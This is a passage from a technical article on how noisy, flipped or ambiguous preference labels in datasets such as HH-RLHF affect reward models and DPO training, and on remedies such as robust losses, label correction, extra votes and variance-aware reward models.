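As long as ε is below 0.5, the answer that most judges prefer also gets most of the recorded labels. With unlimited labels, a reward model would learn a score gap of $\log\big(\tilde p/(1-\tilde p)\big)$. It would put the two answers in the right order but underestimate the difference between them.

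| True score gap | Learned gap, ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 1.32 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| Unlimited | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

Close pairs keep about $1-2\varepsilon$ of their gap. Clear pairs keep a smaller fraction, because even if every judge prefers the same answer, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels will go against it. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, true gaps of 2 and 4 become 0.99 and 1.32, so the model learns similar gaps for clear and overwhelming preferences.

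The shrunken gaps also no longer add up. If answer A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4. After flips at ε = 0.2, the three gaps are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its scores can't match all three gaps.

How much this matters depends on how a developer uses the scores. In best-of-N selection, a chat model writes N answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order counts, so in this ideal case random flips would do no harm. In reinforcement learning and DPO, the size of the gap determines how far the chat model moves from the reference model. With β = 0.1 and no flipped labels, an ideal DPO model shifts the log-ratio by 39 on a pair where 98% of people agree. With ε = 0.2, the shift is only 13. A smaller β would make up for part of this difference.

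Honest disagreement doesn't cause this shrinkage, because the Bradley–Terry model allows for it, but it can look like a great deal of noise. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) scored pairs of answers with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, then drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probability. Of the 300,000 labels, 33.6% favored the answer with the lower score. Most of these must have been on pairs with similar scores.

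Aouad and colleagues trained smaller reward models on both the noiseless and the noisy labels, then used the models to select answers. With noiseless labels, the best improvement they could get grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The same curve fitted the noisy-label results well, though slightly less closely ($R^2$ fell from 0.992 to 0.951 for the smallest model), so extra labels keep helping in much the same pattern. Noise could still reduce the improvement, because a lower curve of the same shape would fit equally well.

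### Why real training does worse than this

Real datasets are finite, and flips make each label less informative. At a flip rate of ε, a researcher needs about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels as without flips to find out which of two close answers most people prefer. That is 2.8 times as many at ε = 0.2, 6 times at 0.3, 25 times at 0.4 and 100 times at 0.45. Noise should therefore do little damage at first and much more as the flip rate approaches one half.

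The loss also gives a wrong label more influence when the model confidently ranks the pair correctly. Each pair's gradient is weighted by $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, where the margin measures how strongly the model favours the answer labelled better. The weight is 0.95 at a margin of −3, about twenty times the 0.05 at a margin of 3. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) writes the gradient from a mislabelled pair as −γ times the gradient from the same pair labelled correctly. Under Bradley–Terry, γ equals $e^{m}$, where $m$ is the model's margin in favour of the answer that is actually better.

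If one label in ten is wrong, a model that treats similar pairs alike settles at a gap of 2.2, the upper limit for ε = 0.1 in the table. But a large network can tell the pairs apart by their wording. Suppose 90 correctly labelled pairs have reached a margin of 3, and ten wrongly labelled pairs are at −3. The 90 correct labels then pull on the model with a combined strength of about 4, while the ten wrong ones pull the other way with a strength of more than 9, so the easiest way to lower the loss further is to memorise the wrong labels.

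A pair with a single hard label also has no finite best margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for labels that also record how strong a preference is. If a model already fits every training label, multiplying all its scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 lowers the loss further, and this can be repeated without limit. They also trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on the benchmark RewardBench. In the pairs it ranked wrongly, it scored the worse response higher by 3.8 points on average and by as much as 20. Taken literally, a gap of 20 means that about one person in 500 million would disagree with the model's ranking.

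Developers have run into this problem. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when reward models train on the same data a second time. The effect was milder on HH-RLHF, where validation accuracy levelled off after the first pass.

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) give reasons to doubt that everything a reward model learns late is mislabelled. They trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on 25 random subsets of a dataset, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and missing from 5. Then they compared the probability the model gave to the preferred answer when it had trained on the pair and when it had not. A large difference means that the model had to see that pair to get it right. They did this for PRISM and for a second dataset of conversations rated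 by users.

The best general predictor of memorisation was the strength of the user's preference. Models fitted the strongly preferred answers very well if they had trained on them, but hardly better than other answers if they had not. This is partly by design in PRISM, where the training loss took the strength of the preference into account, but the pattern was similar in the second dataset, where the loss did not.

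Models also had to memorise pairs that broke simple rules, such as those where the chosen answer was shorter or a refusal. In some of the most memorised pairs in PRISM, the chosen answer was a single word. A correct label on a sensible refusal can therefore be as hard to learn as a wrong label. Verhoeven and colleagues did not add wrong labels to their data, so they can't say how many of the memorised pairs were mislabelled.

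### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF at random

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* reversed 30% of the labels in four datasets and reports how much of each reward model's best accuracy remained.

| Starting model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS (votes by chatbot users) | SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
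| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

The paper calls all four datasets extremely robust to noise. The HH-RLHF figures are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because guessing also retains most of a model's best accuracy. If the best accuracy is 70%, guessing, which is right 50% of the time, retains 71% of it. On the same assumption, the base Llama 2 model fell from 70% to about 55%, which is close to guessing, while the chat version fell to 65%.

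The chat version had an advantage because Meta had already trained it partly on HH-RLHF with the original labels. That doesn't explain why the base model also did worse than the two much smaller ones. There is no similar drop on UltraFeedback or LMSYS, where we would also expect one if larger models memorised wrong labels faster.

*Aligning to Illusions* ran a finer version of the test on HH-RLHF. It trained each reward model for one pass, repeated every condition with three or five random seeds, and left the test labels unchanged. The 86-million-parameter model's accuracy fell by 0.9 points with 10% of the training labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20%, and 4.5 points with 30%. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it fell by 17.4 points, to chance.

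The true drops are slightly larger than these, because some of the test labels are wrong too. If 15% of them are wrong, a true drop of 10 points shows up as 7.

Many changes in the rankings also cancel out and so don't affect accuracy. With 10% of the labels swapped, the model ranked 11.3% of the test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6% of the pairs must have gone from right to wrong and about 5% from wrong to right. Some of these changes would probably happen between any two training runs. With 30% of the labels swapped, the rankings differed on 20.4% of pairs.

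The margins were much more sensitive, halving at a swap rate of about 16% for the small model and 33% for the 2-billion-parameter model. By the formula above, margins should halve at a flip rate of 10% for pairs with a true gap of 4, 20% for a gap of 2, and 25% for very close pairs. The small model's result fits this range well. The larger model's margins halved at a higher rate than the formula allows, so a single pass can't have brought it to the ideal limit. The 33% figure is also less certain, because it comes from a curve fitted to five swap rates, with no measurement between 30% and 50%.

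The paper adds the rate of these swaps to an assumed 10–15% of labels that were already wrong, which overstates the total because random swaps also correct some existing mistakes. If 15% of labels are wrong and 16% are then swapped at random, about 26% end up wrong, not 31%.

Both papers found that flipping labels mainly makes reward models less certain. In *Aligning to Illusions*, the share of test pairs that the small model ranked correctly with high confidence fell from 39% to almost nothing as the share of flipped labels rose to 50%, while confident errors became no more common. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipping 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback improved calibration. The average difference between predicted and actual win rates fell from 0.18 to 0.09, presumably because the original model was overconfident.

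### Using the corrupted reward models to choose answers

*Aligning to Illusions* used best-of-N selection to test whether weaker margins lead to worse answers. A chat model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts from HH-RLHF. Each corrupted reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 64, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that answer.

Best-of-N selection with a reward model trained on the original labels raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as the share of swapped labels rose, and reached zero at 50%, where the labels are random. In the ideal case, swapping fewer than half the labels preserves the order of the answers, so selection loses nothing. The decline at lower rates therefore shows that real reward models, trained on limited data, get some of the order wrong.

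The choice of judge probably exaggerates the decline. The reward model that scored the selections was trained on the original labels and shared their biases, so it would give higher scores to answers selected by a model trained on the same labels. Human judges might have found a smaller gain from the model trained on uncorrupted labels and a smaller loss from the others.

The paper also notes that the highest score rose with N for every reward model, including the one trained on coin tosses. This has to happen with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores can't be lower than the highest of the first 32. A developer therefore can't use a reward model's own scores to check whether selection is working.

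### Results for DPO and for graded labels

DPO seems to tolerate random flips about as well. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) trained chat models on two datasets with increasing shares of flipped labels, ten times each.

| Labels flipped at random | DPO win rate, HH-RLHF | DPO win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
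| 30% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate on either dataset by only about 5 points. Two losses designed to correct for noise did no better than ordinary DPO here, though others did. Pairwise accuracy can fall further. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), the accuracy of one of these corrected versions of DPO fell from 63.5% to 55.3% at the same flip rate, losing more than half of its advantage over guessing.

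Experiments on HH-RLHF can't start from clean labels, because nobody knows which ones are right. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) avoided this problem by treating a large reward model's scores as correct. The researchers trained the reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness data, had a smaller model write new pairs of answers, and used the reward model's scores to label them. They then added noise to the labels, trained the smaller model on them with DPO, and used the reward model to compare its answers before and after DPO. They did the same for summaries of Reddit posts.

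Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, another 10 points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, but fewer than half at 50%. The sharp decline near 50% is expected, because the number of labels needed rises from 25 times the original at 40% noise to 100 times at 45%. The tests on HH-RLHF that stopped at 40% may have missed the range where noise lowers the win rate most.

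Afsharrad and colleagues tested reward models on labels that run from −3 (much worse) to 3 (much better). When they replaced 25% of the labels with random ones, the average RewardBench score fell from 84.3% to 80.4%, and when they replaced 50%, it fell to 75.7%. A random label does less harm than a flipped one because it has a 3/7 chance of preferring the wrong response, a 3/7 chance of preferring the right one, and a 1/7 chance of being a tie. Replacing half of the labels therefore reverses only about 21% of them, so a drop of almost 9 points is fairly large for the number of reversals.

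Changing the strength of a preference did almost no harm. When Afsharrad and colleagues moved every label up or down by one step, the score was 84.6%. A one-step move can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference. Moving only some of the labels gave lower scores, between 80.8% and 82.9%, which suggests that differences of a few points in these tests are partly due to chance.

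### Flips that depend on the pair

Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be spread evenly, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets the flip rate depend on the prompt and on how the two answers are related. The formula for random flips then applies to each kind of pair with its own rate, and the model can learn the wrong order for some pairs even when the average rate is low. Suppose workers choose the worse answer 60% of the time on one kind of request, which makes up 5% of the data, and 10% of the time on everything else. The average flip rate is 12.5%, but the model learns the wrong order for that kind of request, and more data with the same flip rates reinforces the error.

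*Aligning to Illusions* tested uneven noise by swapping the labels on either the 30% of HH-RLHF pairs with the highest margins ("easy swap") or the 30% with the lowest ("hard swap"). The reward models still learned most of what they had learned from the original labels after the easy swap, but almost none of it after the hard swap. Compared with the model trained on the original labels, the small model ranked 40% of the test pairs differently after the hard swap, 23% after the easy swap, and 20% after a random swap of 30% of the labels.

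This is a surprising result, because the label on a close pair carries little information to begin with. Take a dataset in which 30% of pairs have a true gap of 3, 40% have a gap of 1 and 30% have a gap of 0.2:

| Labels swapped | Labels that favour the better answer |
|---|---|
| None | 74% |
| The closest 30% of pairs | 71% |
| A random 30% of pairs | 60% |
| The clearest 30% of pairs | 47% |

Swapping labels should do the most damage on the clearest pairs and hardly any on the closest ones. The paper suggests that close pairs supply most of the learning signal, which is partly true, since a pair with a margin of 0 gets about ten times as much weight in the gradient as one with a margin of 3. But swapping the clear pair's label changes its margin to −3, which gives it almost twice the weight of the close pair.

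The paper does not specify which model's margins it used, or whether negative margins count as low. If the margins came from a model trained on the original labels and negative ones counted as low, most of the lowest 30% would be pairs that the model ranks against their labels. Swapping those should make the labels more consistent, and when Wang and colleagues swapped the lowest 10%, their reward model learned faster. If low instead meant close to zero, regardless of sign, the hard swap would affect only close pairs and do little harm.

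Neither definition predicts the reported result, which looks like what the calculation predicts if the names of the two conditions were switched. A sorting mistake could cause this, though the paper shows no evidence of one. The margins may also have tracked a visible feature such as length, so that swapping all the pairs at one end would teach the model a false rule. Repeating the experiment with published margins, such as those from Wang and colleagues' ensemble, would help identify the cause.

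Gao, Alon and Metzler also found that noise mostly affecting close pairs did about as much harm as random flips at the same overall noise rate, which is evidence against the idea that it is far worse. They tested two kinds of this noise, one that drew labels from Bradley–Terry probabilities and one that added random errors to the scores before comparing them.

Noise on close pairs should have done less harm than random flips, according to the calculation above. At a 40% noise rate on the helpfulness task, the Bradley–Terry labels still preserved about 41% of every score gap, while random flips preserve at most 20%. The win rate may not show this difference because it measures only which answer is better, not by how much.

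In *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) explain mathematically why clear preferences make learning easier. They study regret, the true score lost by picking the answer that the learned reward model ranks first instead of the best one. An error in the learned scores causes regret only if it is large enough to change which answer comes first, so wide gaps protect against small errors. Their upper bound on regret is proportional to

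$$\big(\text{squared error of the learned scores}\big)^{1/(3-2\alpha)}$$

Here α ranges from 0, where close calls may be common, towards 1, where nearly every prompt has a clearly best answer. If the squared error is 0.001, this expression is 0.1 at α = 0 and approaches 0.001 as α approaches 1. These are worst-case guarantees, so the difference in practice may be smaller.

They also ran a simulation with two possible answers per prompt, a known true score for each, and about 16,000 training comparisons. In 10% to 80% of the comparisons, they replaced the true probability of preferring the first answer with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6, making the label nearly a coin toss. As that share grew, average regret on clean test data rose and results varied more between runs.

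The simulation turned some comparisons into coin tosses without changing the difference in quality between the answers. Luo and colleagues describe these comparisons as ambiguous, but they could include ones that 98% of people would have decided the same way. On average, this is equivalent to randomly flipping labels at half the rate, so turning 80% of the comparisons into coin tosses is like setting ε = 0.4.

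Ambiguous pairs should do much less damage when the two answers are about equally good, because ranking them wrongly barely lowers the quality of the model's answers. But when the ambiguity comes from people applying different standards, even a model that learns the majority's choice perfectly will give answers that the minority thinks are clearly worse.

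## What can be done, and what each remedy assumes about the labels

A developer who thinks workers sometimes click the wrong button can change the training loss. One who thinks people honestly disagree needs to collect more votes, and one who trusts an AI judge can have it relabel the data. Each remedy works only if the developer is right about the noise, and some do harm if the labels were already fine.

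### Correcting the loss for random flips

The simplest remedies use one flip rate ε for the whole dataset. Write $\ell(m) = -\log\sigma(m)$ for the ordinary loss on a pair with margin $m$. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes in the loss for the opposite label:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)$$

Robust DPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed in 2024, subtracts the opposite loss and rescales the result:

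$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With ε = 0.2 and a margin of 1, the ordinary loss is 0.313, and it would be 1.313 with the opposite label. The smoothed loss is 0.8 × 0.313 + 0.2 × 1.313 = 0.513. The robust loss is (0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020.

The robust loss can be negative on a single pair because only its average has to match the ordinary loss on the intended label. If the label is reversed, the same model has a margin of −1 on that pair and a robust loss of 1.647. With 80% of labels intact and 20% reversed, the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, which is the ordinary loss on the intended label. The robust loss is therefore unbiased if ε is correct.

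When ε = 0.2, the smoothed loss on a single pair is lowest at a margin of 1.39, and training reduces any larger margin. This limits how far a model can memorise a wrong label, but smoothing also adds to the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. The table shows the gaps each loss would produce with unlimited data and 20% of the labels flipped.

| True score gap | Ordinary loss | Smoothed loss | Robust loss |
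|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.34 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.32 | 0.72 | 4 |
| Unlimited | 1.39 | 0.75 | Unlimited |

In *PLC-DPO*, label smoothing on unaltered UltraFeedback beat ordinary DPO in only 3 of 21 comparisons across three models and seven sets of prompts.

The robust loss has the opposite weakness. On a single pair it has no minimum, and its gradient weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.33 here, however large the margin. With limited data, a large model can still memorise wrong labels, and the loss keeps increasing the margins in favour of those labels.

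If no labels are flipped but a developer assumes 20% are, the robust loss exaggerates the gaps between answers. A true gap of 1 becomes 2.04, and where more than 80% of people agree, the gap grows without limit. The robust loss also amplifies mistakes that workers share. If 60% of workers prefer the worse answer on some kind of request, the ordinary loss gives that answer a lead of 0.41, and the robust loss widens it to 0.69.

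A single ε also misdescribes noise that is concentrated on close pairs. Suppose 2% of labels favor the worse answer in the clear half of a dataset and 38% do in the close half, for an average of 20%. With ε = 0.2, the robust loss increases the gaps on the clear pairs without limit and raises a gap of 0.5 on the close pairs to 0.87. If the 38% are the labelers' real preferences, the gap of 0.5 needed no correction. If they are mistakes on pairs that careful judges would decide almost unanimously, 0.87 is far too small.

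Nor does anyone know the right ε for HH-RLHF, since none of the published noise estimates measures a flip rate directly.

### Giving each pair its own correction

Soft labels replace the single ε with a probability $p$ for each pair. The loss becomes $p\,\ell(m) + (1-p)\,\ell(-m)$, which is lowest at a margin of 0.41 when $p$ is 60% and 2.94 when $p$ is 95%. An adaptive margin instead subtracts a target $\mu$ from $m$, giving $\ell(m-\mu)$. When a pair with a target of 3 reaches a margin of 3, its gradient weight is still 0.5, compared with 0.05 under the ordinary loss, so training continues to separate the answers people feel strongly about.

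Someone has to supply $p$ or $\mu$. The strength ratings from Anthropic's workers would have been a natural source, but the training data omits them. Wang and colleagues used the average margins of their ten reward models. This works for misclicks and near-ties, but it also weakens or reverses labels that reflect a sincere minority preference.

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, combined a change to the loss with filtering. Ordinary DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks against their labels. ROPO reduces this weight once the disagreement becomes large:

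$$w = \frac{4\alpha}{(1+\alpha)^2}\;\sigma(-m)\,\big(1+\alpha\,\sigma(m)\big)$$

The setting $\alpha$ controls how cautious the method is. The figures below use $\alpha = 9$ as an illustration.

| Margin | Weight in ordinary DPO | Weight in ROPO |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| −6 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

After a round of training, ROPO drops the pairs with the highest losses, generates new answers to make up for the lost prompts, and trains again. Liang and colleagues show that filtering by the ordinary DPO loss is unreliable halfway through training. If 60% of people prefer the better answer and 30% of labels are flipped, the model's probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values before a correct label is sure to have a lower loss than a flipped one.

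With 40% of labels flipped at random, ROPO's win rate fell by at most 4% across three datasets. But ordinary DPO lost only about 5 points at the same flip rate in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, though on different data.

ROPO treats strong disagreement between the model and a label as a sign that the label is wrong. On the model-centred view, many of these pairs are correctly labelled but hard, so ROPO would suppress or discard correct labels.

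### Reversing labels during training

PLC-DPO, from 2026, goes further and reverses suspicious labels while the model trains. For each batch (the group of pairs behind one update), it works as follows:

1. It computes each pair's ordinary DPO margin.
2. It subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their running standard deviation. The result, $z$, shows how a pair compares with the others.
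3. It turns $z$ into three weights that add up to 1, for keeping the label, reversing it and treating the pair as a tie. In the simplest setting these are proportional to $e^{z}$, $e^{-z}$ and $e^{-|z|}$.
4. It uses the weights to mix three losses: the ordinary one, the one for the opposite label, and one that pulls the margin towards zero.
5. It blends this mixture with the ordinary DPO loss. The mixture counts for nothing early in training, and later counts for more when one of the three weights dominates.

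At $z = -2$, the simplest setting puts 96% of the weight on reversing the label. At $z = 0$ the three weights are equal, and the method falls back on ordinary DPO.

Because the second step makes $z$ relative to the average, a pair with a positive but below-average margin has a negative $z$, and the method starts to lean towards reversing a label that the model supports. A higher starting weight for "keep" can offset this. The tie state has little influence, because in the simplest setting its weight never exceeds the larger of the other two. Removing the tie state lowered the average win rate of a 1.5-billion-parameter model only from 59.0% to 57.6%, while removing the reversal lowered it to 51.6%.

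Most of the tests used a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series as the judge. The table gives average win rates for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against ordinary DPO trained on the same labels.

| Training data | Labels flipped on purpose | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nectar | None | 50.0% | 25.9% |
| Nectar | 20% | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Nectar | 30% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| ORPO-mix | None | 50.9% | 50.3% |
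| ORPO-mix | 20% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| ORPO-mix | 30% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| HH-RLHF | None | 56.5% | 53.1% |

Nectar and ORPO-mix are comparatively clean, and PLC-DPO gained nothing on them until the researchers flipped some of the labels. ROPO did far worse than ordinary DPO on unaltered Nectar, possibly because its filter was discarding good pairs, though a rival team ran that version of ROPO.

PLC-DPO's advantage on HH-RLHF, the most relevant result here, is modest, and label correction may not explain all of it. Every method eventually made the model worse, because the answers in HH-RLHF are poorer than those the model could already write before preference training. Correcting a label does not improve either answer in the pair. PLC-DPO's decline came later than the others', so part of its advantage may come from learning less from bad answers.

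The method also detects flipped labels imprecisely. With 20% of the labels flipped, it gave reversing the label an average weight of 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for untouched ones. There are four times as many untouched pairs, so about 62% of the total reversing weight fell on untouched labels, though some of those were probably wrong already. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 200 of the answers from models trained on unaltered UltraFeedback, PLC-DPO won 56.75% of comparisons with ordinary DPO and ROPO won 56.5%.

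### Flips that follow a rule

Most tests of these methods flip labels at random, which favors any method that looks for labels at odds with the general pattern. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, also flipped labels based on response length, so that the wrong labels train a model to prefer shorter responses.

For each batch, GAPO moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the average margin, and measures how far each pair's margin falls. It then gives less weight in the real update to the pairs whose margins fall furthest, without trying to identify which labels are wrong. The extra step roughly doubles the training time compared with SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

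They trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and compared GAPO with ordinary DPO and Dr. DPO, the corrected loss from *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. The figures are pairwise accuracy, calculated from each trained model's own scores.

| Labels flipped | DPO | Dr. DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 20%, at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40%, at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
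| 10%, by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20%, by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40%, by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

With random flips, the three methods stay within five points of each other at every rate tested. Flips based on length do far more damage, and from 20% upwards Dr. DPO does worse than guessing. This is probably because a model can learn flips that follow a rule. Once it does, the correctly labelled exceptions have the high losses, so a method that gives less weight to high losses discounts the evidence against the rule. Real workers who favour confident answers with dead links produce this kind of noise.

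Label noise harms GAPO less but still harms it, and GAPO's weights only weakly separate flipped pairs from unflipped ones. In a run with 20% of labels flipped at random, only 30.1% of the pairs in the lowest-weighted fifth had flipped labels.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* instead compares labels with the reward model's predictions for similar answers. Its method, SelectiveRM, trains a reward model that grades single answers. It places each prompt and answer in a space where similar texts lie close together. It then matches labelled examples with the reward model's current predictions, and each match has a penalty that rises with the distance between the texts and with the gap between label and prediction. In each update, the method matches only the share κ of the data with the lowest penalties and ignores the rest. An example whose label contradicts the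 predictions for everything similar to it has a high penalty, so the model doesn't learn from it.

The researchers flipped training labels in three datasets and tested on unaltered labels. Compared with ordinary training, their method reduced mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback, and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. They chose these datasets because their own check had flagged few of the labels, and did not include HH-RLHF, where it had flagged 39%.

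The best κ was about 1 minus the flip rate, so a developer again needs to estimate the noise. According to the paper, the method may also fail when wrong labels follow a systematic pattern, for example when annotators share a preference for invented links.

### Collecting labels that can record disagreement

Changing the loss cannot recover a split vote from a single label. If ambiguity is the main problem, a developer has to collect more data from people, and the cost depends on the kind of data. The table uses the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF.

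| What people provide | Extra judgements |
|---|---|
| A "tie" or "both bad" option in the original task | None |
| Five votes instead of one on 5,000 pairs | 20,000 |
| Five votes instead of one on every pair | 643,200 |
| A grade of bad, normal or good for every answer | 321,600 |

Extra votes also help if the noise comes from careless workers rather than ambiguous pairs. If each worker independently errs on 20% of clear pairs, the majority of five errs on only 6%. But extra votes amplify mistakes that most workers share. If 70% of workers prefer an answer with a dead link, the majority of five will prefer it 84% of the time. Using the vote share as a soft label avoids this amplification, but the model still learns the workers' 70% preference for that answer.

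Five votes on a pair give only a rough estimate of how annotators split, with a standard error of about 22 percentage points when the split is even. For a reward model that generalises across similar pairs, one vote on each of five new pairs is usually more useful than five votes on the same pair. Repeated votes are most useful on a sample of pairs, where they can show how much of the dataset is ambiguous.

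A "both bad" option is cheaper and records when judges find both answers bad, which votes between two answers can't. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, the first version of the study with eight reward models, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) found that their three judges agreed with each other more on harmlessness pairs than on helpfulness pairs. They attribute this partly to the judges agreeing that both answers were bad, which a forced choice would have hidden.

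The option leaves fewer usable comparisons, and some workers might choose it to avoid a difficult decision. Bradley–Terry also can't distinguish two equally bad answers from two equally good ones, because both pairs have a score gap of zero. A developer who wants the model to avoid both bad answers has to write a better third answer or grade each answer separately.

### Reward models that predict a spread as well as a score

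Once a dataset has several votes per pair, a reward model can learn how much people differ over each answer. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, treat an answer's value as a bell curve with mean $r$ and standard deviation $s$. The chance that a person prefers the first answer is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1 - r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}}\right)$$

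where $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. If the means differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, 92% of people prefer the better answer. If both spreads are 2, only 64% do. A Bradley–Terry model can represent the second case only by shrinking the score gap to 0.57, as if the answers were close in quality.

Votes on pairs alone can't determine the spreads. Multiplying every mean and every spread by 3 leaves every probability unchanged, so a model could learn either version. Fang and colleagues therefore add two yes-or-no labels, called anchors, for each answer, one for whether it passes a low bar and one for whether it passes a high bar.

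Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1, and an answer has an 84% chance of passing the first and a 50% chance of passing the second. The low bar must then be one standard deviation below the mean and the high bar at the mean, so the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 2.

Fang and colleagues had no human grades, so they took the anchors from a Skywork reward model or from DeepSeek language models. They tested the method on four datasets with several votes per pair, none of them HH-RLHF. A 3-billion-parameter reward model trained on MultiPref's votes reached these accuracies:

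| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P (human preferences) |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry with vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% |

Predicting a spread made little difference until the anchors were added. But the anchors also give the model another AI's judgment of every answer, which could improve its accuracy even without a spread. A Bradley–Terry model trained with the same judgments would be a fairer comparison. On PPE-P, the anchored model did slightly worse than the plain model in this test, but slightly better when both were trained on another dataset, HelpSteer3.

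A developer can use the spread to choose answers cautiously, by scoring each one at its tenth percentile, $r - 1.28\,s$. An answer with mean 3 and spread 2 then scores 0.44, lower than the 1.36 for an answer with mean 2 and spread 0.5. In the researchers' best-of-N tests, scoring at lower percentiles led to answers that a larger reward model rated higher.

If careless workers cause the disagreement, the model learns it as a property of the answers. If people disagree because they want different things, a large spread shows that an answer is divisive, but a developer needs to know something about the voters to tell which users would like it.

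### Relabelling with committees and AI judges

Cleaning the data changes the labels but not the loss. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen answer suggests talking with the dog and letting it say what it needs, and the rejected one suggests a bed and toys. All eight models in the committee rank the rejected answer higher, and few people would object to flipping that label.

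Another user asks which dog breed is the smallest. In the chosen answer, the assistant says it doesn't know. In the rejected one, it asks whether the user has a specific type of dog in mind. Most of the committee prefers the rejected answer here too. But neither answer is useful, so flipping the label would only replace one weak preference with another.

To find the causes of bad labels, Yeh and colleagues examined pairs whose labels conflicted with the choices of all eight models and at least two of the three human judges. They attributed 64% of these labels to clear mistakes, 18% to pairs in which both answers were bad, and 18% to subjective requests or differing standards. So about a third of these labels were not clear mistakes, even though both people and models disagreed with them.

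Their method, source-aware cleaning, uses these findings to clean the dataset automatically, without new human labels. They trained Llama-3-8B on the result, HH-Clean, and had GPT-4 compare it with the same model trained on the original data. The model trained on HH-Clean won or tied up to 77% of the time, the best result among 11 cleaning methods. That figure is hard to interpret because it includes ties. Wang and colleagues' flipped labels did not improve helpfulness, yet their 20 wins and 60 ties in 100 comparisons would score 80% on the same measure.

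Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used more human work and applied it where their reward model was weakest. They gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, people labelled a trusted set under a strict protocol. The labellers had to check facts with a search engine and could use AI tools, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The fact-checking requirement addresses the problem of dead links, which Anthropic's workers missed.

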